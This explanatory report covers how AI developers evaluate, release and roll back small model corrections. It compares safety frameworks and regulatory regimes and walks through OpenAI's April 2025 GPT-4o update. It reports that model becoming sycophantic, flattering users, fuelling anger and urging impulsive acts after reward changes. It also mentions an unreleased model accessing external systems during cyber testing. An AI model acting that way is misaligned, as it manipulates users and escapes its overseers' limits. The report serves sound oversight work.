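| Cars: UN Regulation 156 | The software versions behind each approval | The manufacturer first, under audited procedures; the authority if the approval is affected | Test results that still cover the updated vehicle |
| Aircraft: DO-178C | The approved software configuration | The manufacturer proposes a classification; the regulator oversees it | Tests of code that the change could not have affected |
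| Banks: US guidance of 2026 | Nothing, though banks keep an inventory of models | The bank, with independent reviewers | No fixed rule; the bank and its reviewers judge |
| Drugs: draft Annex 22 | The model's parameters while in use | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | Earlier tests, if the manufacturer can justify not repeating them |
| Drugs: ICH Q12 | The established conditions of the process | The regulator, which can agree to a protocol in advance | Data on parts of the process that stay the same |
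| Connected products: Cyber Resilience Act | The intended purpose and the risks already assessed | The manufacturer, subject to challenge by national authorities | Tests and documents for unaffected parts |

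## Releasing a correction under a deadline

Regulators set the rules for updating cars, aircraft and medicines, but AI developers mostly write their own in published documents called safety frameworks. In the frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the main reason to repeat a full safety evaluation is a large rise in capability. A small factual correction would rarely cause such a rise, so each company is largely free to decide how to test and release an update like update B.

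### What the developers' own rules require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most specific rule. Under the framework, the company fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it externally. After further training, it compares the new version with the last fully assessed version, using general benchmarks and sometimes short automated tests for dangerous capabilities. It repeats the full assessment if the new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Because the comparison is with the last fully assessed version, a series of small gains should eventually trigger a new assessment. An "appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't name, decides which risks are acceptable.

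OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Covered models go through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, can ask for deeper work such as testing by human experts. The group also decides whether the framework covers an update when this is unclear. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

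According to a footnote in the framework, a fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures if the original model was below the "High" capability level. That exemption no longer covers OpenAI's strongest models, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above High, in September 2026. Constantin (2026) had reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

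A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its obligations in California and under the EU Code of Practice. In it, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model. One of the Code's exceptions to the six-month update requires that a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not *materially* changed. A fine-tune that weakened refusals without changing capabilities would therefore fit OpenAI's exception but not the Code's. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it had reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer held.

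Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes its main risk analysis separately from individual releases, in a Risk Report that covers all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses a newly released model only if that model is significantly more capable than every model covered by its published risk analyses. A similar rule applies to unusually risky models that only its staff use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate. A small fine-tune released just after one report might not appear in a published risk analysis for six months, though Anthropic could still test it before release.

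These rules are meant to detect new capabilities, so they would mostly miss weaker refusals, the most likely side effect of update B. OpenAI even measures dangerous capabilities on a version that rarely refuses, so that refusals can't hide what the model can do. OpenAI also commits to reviewing its safeguards, including refusals, if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but a developer that doesn't test refusals after a fine-tune may never find that evidence.

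### Which updates get a system card

Developers publish their safety test results in documents called system cards. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had their own, even though the version number changed only slightly. In February 2026 Anthropic added a separate Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but considered that conclusion more subjective than it would like. It has proposed that US federal law require developers to update a system card when they substantially modify a model.

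*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company describes its safety tests in system cards for "big new launches". Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not count as one. OpenAI put new weights into ChatGPT under the old name and did not proactively announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had too little information. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) had to make up a name for the new version to discuss it.

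### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI prepares this kind of update by testing many small training changes separately, combining them, and then evaluating the combined model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The same update therefore brought both newer information and a change in personality.

Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery. The model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

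Before release, the update's scores on automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one (an A/B test), and people seemed to like it. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the experienced staff who try out each new model felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the favourable results and released the update.

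The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

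### Why good results gave no protection

A larger test of the same kind would not have helped, because if none of the prompts could reveal sycophancy, adding more would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The A/B test was also weak evidence, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ones. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that it added complexity to its training faster than it extended its tests.

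Update B is much less likely to change a model's personality than OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because it adds a few dozen sentences about one woman, whereas OpenAI altered what it rewarded in training. But neither a refusal test nor an accuracy test would have caught the GPT-4o problem, so a developer also needs people who talk freely to each new version and have the authority to delay it.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction. It committed to blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy to its release tests and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some versions early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It seems to have only partly kept that promise, since it did not specify in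 its autumn 2026 notes on GPT-6 Pro whether the weights had changed.

### A release procedure for corrections

OpenAI first made a quick change outside the weights, then changed the version more slowly. The same order suits Anna Berg's complaint. The developer first blocks the false statement and replays its stored answers to confirm that the block does not change earlier results. Once users no longer see the statement, the developer can correct the weights with time for testing.

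Her correction then joins a batch. If 60 valid requests arrive in a quarter, grouping them into three batches of 20 cuts the rounds of testing from 60 to three. The developer has to test the combined version, because changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o. If a batch fails, the developer can split it in half, retrain each half from the same starting version and repeat with the half that fails. When one person's examples are at fault, this finds them among 20 people in at most five rounds. If both halves pass, the fault probably lies in the combination. Corrections should also be released separately from changes to personality or tools, so that the developer can withdraw those changes without losing the corrections. When OpenAI withdrew its April update, it presumably withdrew the fresher data as well.

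Staged release limits the damage from anything the tests miss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. The developer could then offer the version to volunteers, then to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. A trial on ordinary users may already count as a release under EU law, so any assessment the law requires has to come before the trial. Google DeepMind may skip its own full assessment for low-risk private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

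A small release stage reveals only large problems quickly. Suppose the whole service receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day, and update B raises the failure rate from a well-established 1.0% to 1.6%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about 2,000 dangerous requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That takes 20 days with 1% of users and two days with 10%. In both cases, the new version will have given about 12 more dangerous answers than the old one would have. The 1% stage is most useful against a drastic failure. If the update eliminated half of all refusals, one day at 1% would produce about 50 dangerous answers, and one day at full release would produce about 5,000.

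If the block stays on during these stages and logs every answer it stops, the developer can see how often the new weights still produce the claim about Anna Berg. Users won't see the blocked answers. Written complaints help find problems that nobody thought to test for.

The developer should decide before the first stage what would stop the release. One confirmed severe failure or an unexplained concern shared by two testers might be enough. Someone whose work doesn't depend on the launch should apply the rule, because people are most tempted to explain away a bad sign when a release is nearly finished.

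The developer also needs a record of which earlier results it reused and why. For the batch containing update B, it might look like this:

| Earlier evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tests of knowledge about dangerous viruses | Reuse until the next full evaluation | The training text contains no biology, and a short knowledge test found no change |
| Refusals of dangerous requests | Rerun with reasoning on and off | Fine-tuning often weakens refusals |
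| Resistance to instructions hidden in web pages | Rerun a short version | The search function is the same, but the weights are not |
| Misuse scenarios and scoring rules | Reuse | They don't depend on the weights |

The record should identify the exact weights, system prompt and filters, or nobody will be able to check it later.

### Anna Berg's correction, week by week

Suppose her request arrives on Monday 11 January 2027, so the developer must reply by Thursday 11 February. Its last full evaluation is almost six months old, and the developer decides that the next batch needs a new one. If the evaluation takes 20 working days, it must start by Friday 15 January to finish by the deadline. The developer would have four working days to check her claim, write the examples and train the model, and the staged release would still come after the deadline.

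Hurrying the evaluation would be a poor solution. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and that the extra time had improved their quality. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The developer can meet its deadline with the block instead:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | The request arrives, and staff confirm her identity and reproduce the statement |
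| Tuesday 12 January | The developer turns on the output block in the chatbot and the API |
| Friday 15 January | Staff finish testing the block with other spellings, languages and indirect questions |
| Friday 22 January | The batch closes with her correction and 19 others |
| Friday 29 January | The fine-tuned version passes the quick tests |
| Monday 1 February | The full evaluation starts |
| Thursday 11 February | Last day for the reply to Anna Berg |
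| Friday 26 February | The full evaluation ends |
| Friday 5 March | The developer completes its records and approves the release |
| Monday 8 March | Staff and volunteers start using the new version |
| Monday 15 March | 1% of users receive it |
| Monday 22 March | 10% of users receive it |
| Wednesday 31 March | Everyone receives it, and the block stays on |

The developer has no reason to wait until 11 February to reply. Once the block works, the developer can tell her that it has stopped the known statement in its products, that the underlying model might still produce it, and that a corrected version is due for evaluation. It should also tell her how to report any new wording. It should not claim that it has removed the conviction from the model, because it hasn't yet done so and may not succeed.

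Canada's regulators accepted blocking as a possible alternative to correction, but no European regulator appears to have decided whether a block is enough under the GDPR. The developer is still much better off than if it had relied on the fine-tune alone, because the false statement would then have stayed in public use for about eleven weeks instead of about a day.

If the new version fails its evaluation, the developer keeps the old version in service with the block and tells her that the lasting correction will take longer. A developer without a working block would be under far more pressure to release the failed version.

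### Checkpoints for continual learning

A developer can still run these steps on a model that keeps learning after release if it separates learning from release. It trains a copy in the background, saves the weights at fixed intervals as checkpoints, and gives users only a checkpoint that has passed its tests. The fixed intervals matter because a check like Google DeepMind's comes when a training run ends, and continual learning may have no end. Anna Berg's correction would wait for the next checkpoint, and the block would stay in place until then.

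*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains possible triggers for new tests. It is a template by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which does not present it as its own recommendation. The template provides for lighter tests after each phase of later training, before the model gets new tools, and each time the effective computation used in training doubles. A full assessment follows if the model's capabilities, tendencies or configuration change materially. The doubling rule would be far too loose for small corrections, because for the model with 100 billion weights in the earlier calculation, doubling the original computation would take more than 600 million fine-tunes the size of update B. A limit based on dates or on the number of new examples would work better.

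With weekly checkpoints, the developer would also save about four more before the full evaluation of the first one finished. It could run automated tests on every checkpoint and a full evaluation on one each quarter, comparing each new checkpoint with the last fully evaluated one. If a checkpoint failed, the developer would have to restart the background training from the last good one and leave out the suspect data, because the damage could otherwise carry over into every later checkpoint.

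OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to produce structured safety documents before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. This earlier check matters if a model can do harm before release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of this kind in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

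Checkpoints work less well when a system learns separately from each user. If every user's copy had its own weights, no single checkpoint could represent them all. Lambert points out that ChatGPT's memory is already extremely hard to test, because OpenAI would need to invent test users who together cover the whole range of normal use.

### Rolling back without restoring the error

If update B turns out to weaken refusals, the developer can return to the previous version, which has a known safety record. But that version produces the invented conviction. Returning to it also restores the errors about the other 19 people in the batch, even if only one person's examples weakened the refusals.

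The developer can prevent this by keeping the blocks outside the model, in a layer that applies to every version. A rollback would remove any block built into the new version's settings, and the old weights would make that block necessary again. The developer should leave all 20 blocks on until the new version has been stable for some time, and could keep the block on a serious accusation permanently.

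Restoring the old weights doesn't necessarily restore the system that the developer evaluated. If the developer has since added a search tool, nobody has tested the old weights with that tool. The developer should save the weights, system prompt, tools and settings together and restore them together, except for the blocks. Practicing the rollback would also help. OpenAI needed about a day to switch GPT-4o back, and relied on the changed system prompt to limit the harm until then.

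### Customers who keep the old version

Many companies that build products on a model choose a dated snapshot so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. A clinic may have spent weeks validating its software on one snapshot, and a forced change would make it repeat the work. But staying with that snapshot also keeps every factual error in the weights. A tenant-screening company that did the same could still receive the false conviction months after chatbot users had stopped seeing it.

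The developer can reduce this problem by applying the block to old snapshots in its API, as in the timeline. This weakens the promise of stability a little, because a snapshot may stop answering a question it used to answer. The developer should tell customers that it has changed a privacy filter, but it shouldn't publish Anna Berg's name next to the accusation.

A correction made only in the weights reaches these customers when they move to a newer snapshot. If the developer keeps each snapshot available for a year after replacing it, a correction may take a year to reach the last customer. Cutting this period to three months would spread corrections sooner, but the clinic might have to revalidate its software up to four times as often. A longer period seems reasonable for the clinic if its software never answers questions about named people. The tenant-screening company has a much weaker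 case for keeping an old snapshot, because all its reports are about named people.

Neither the block nor a retirement date affects customers who have downloaded a model's weights and run them on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version and notify these customers, but can't make them install it.
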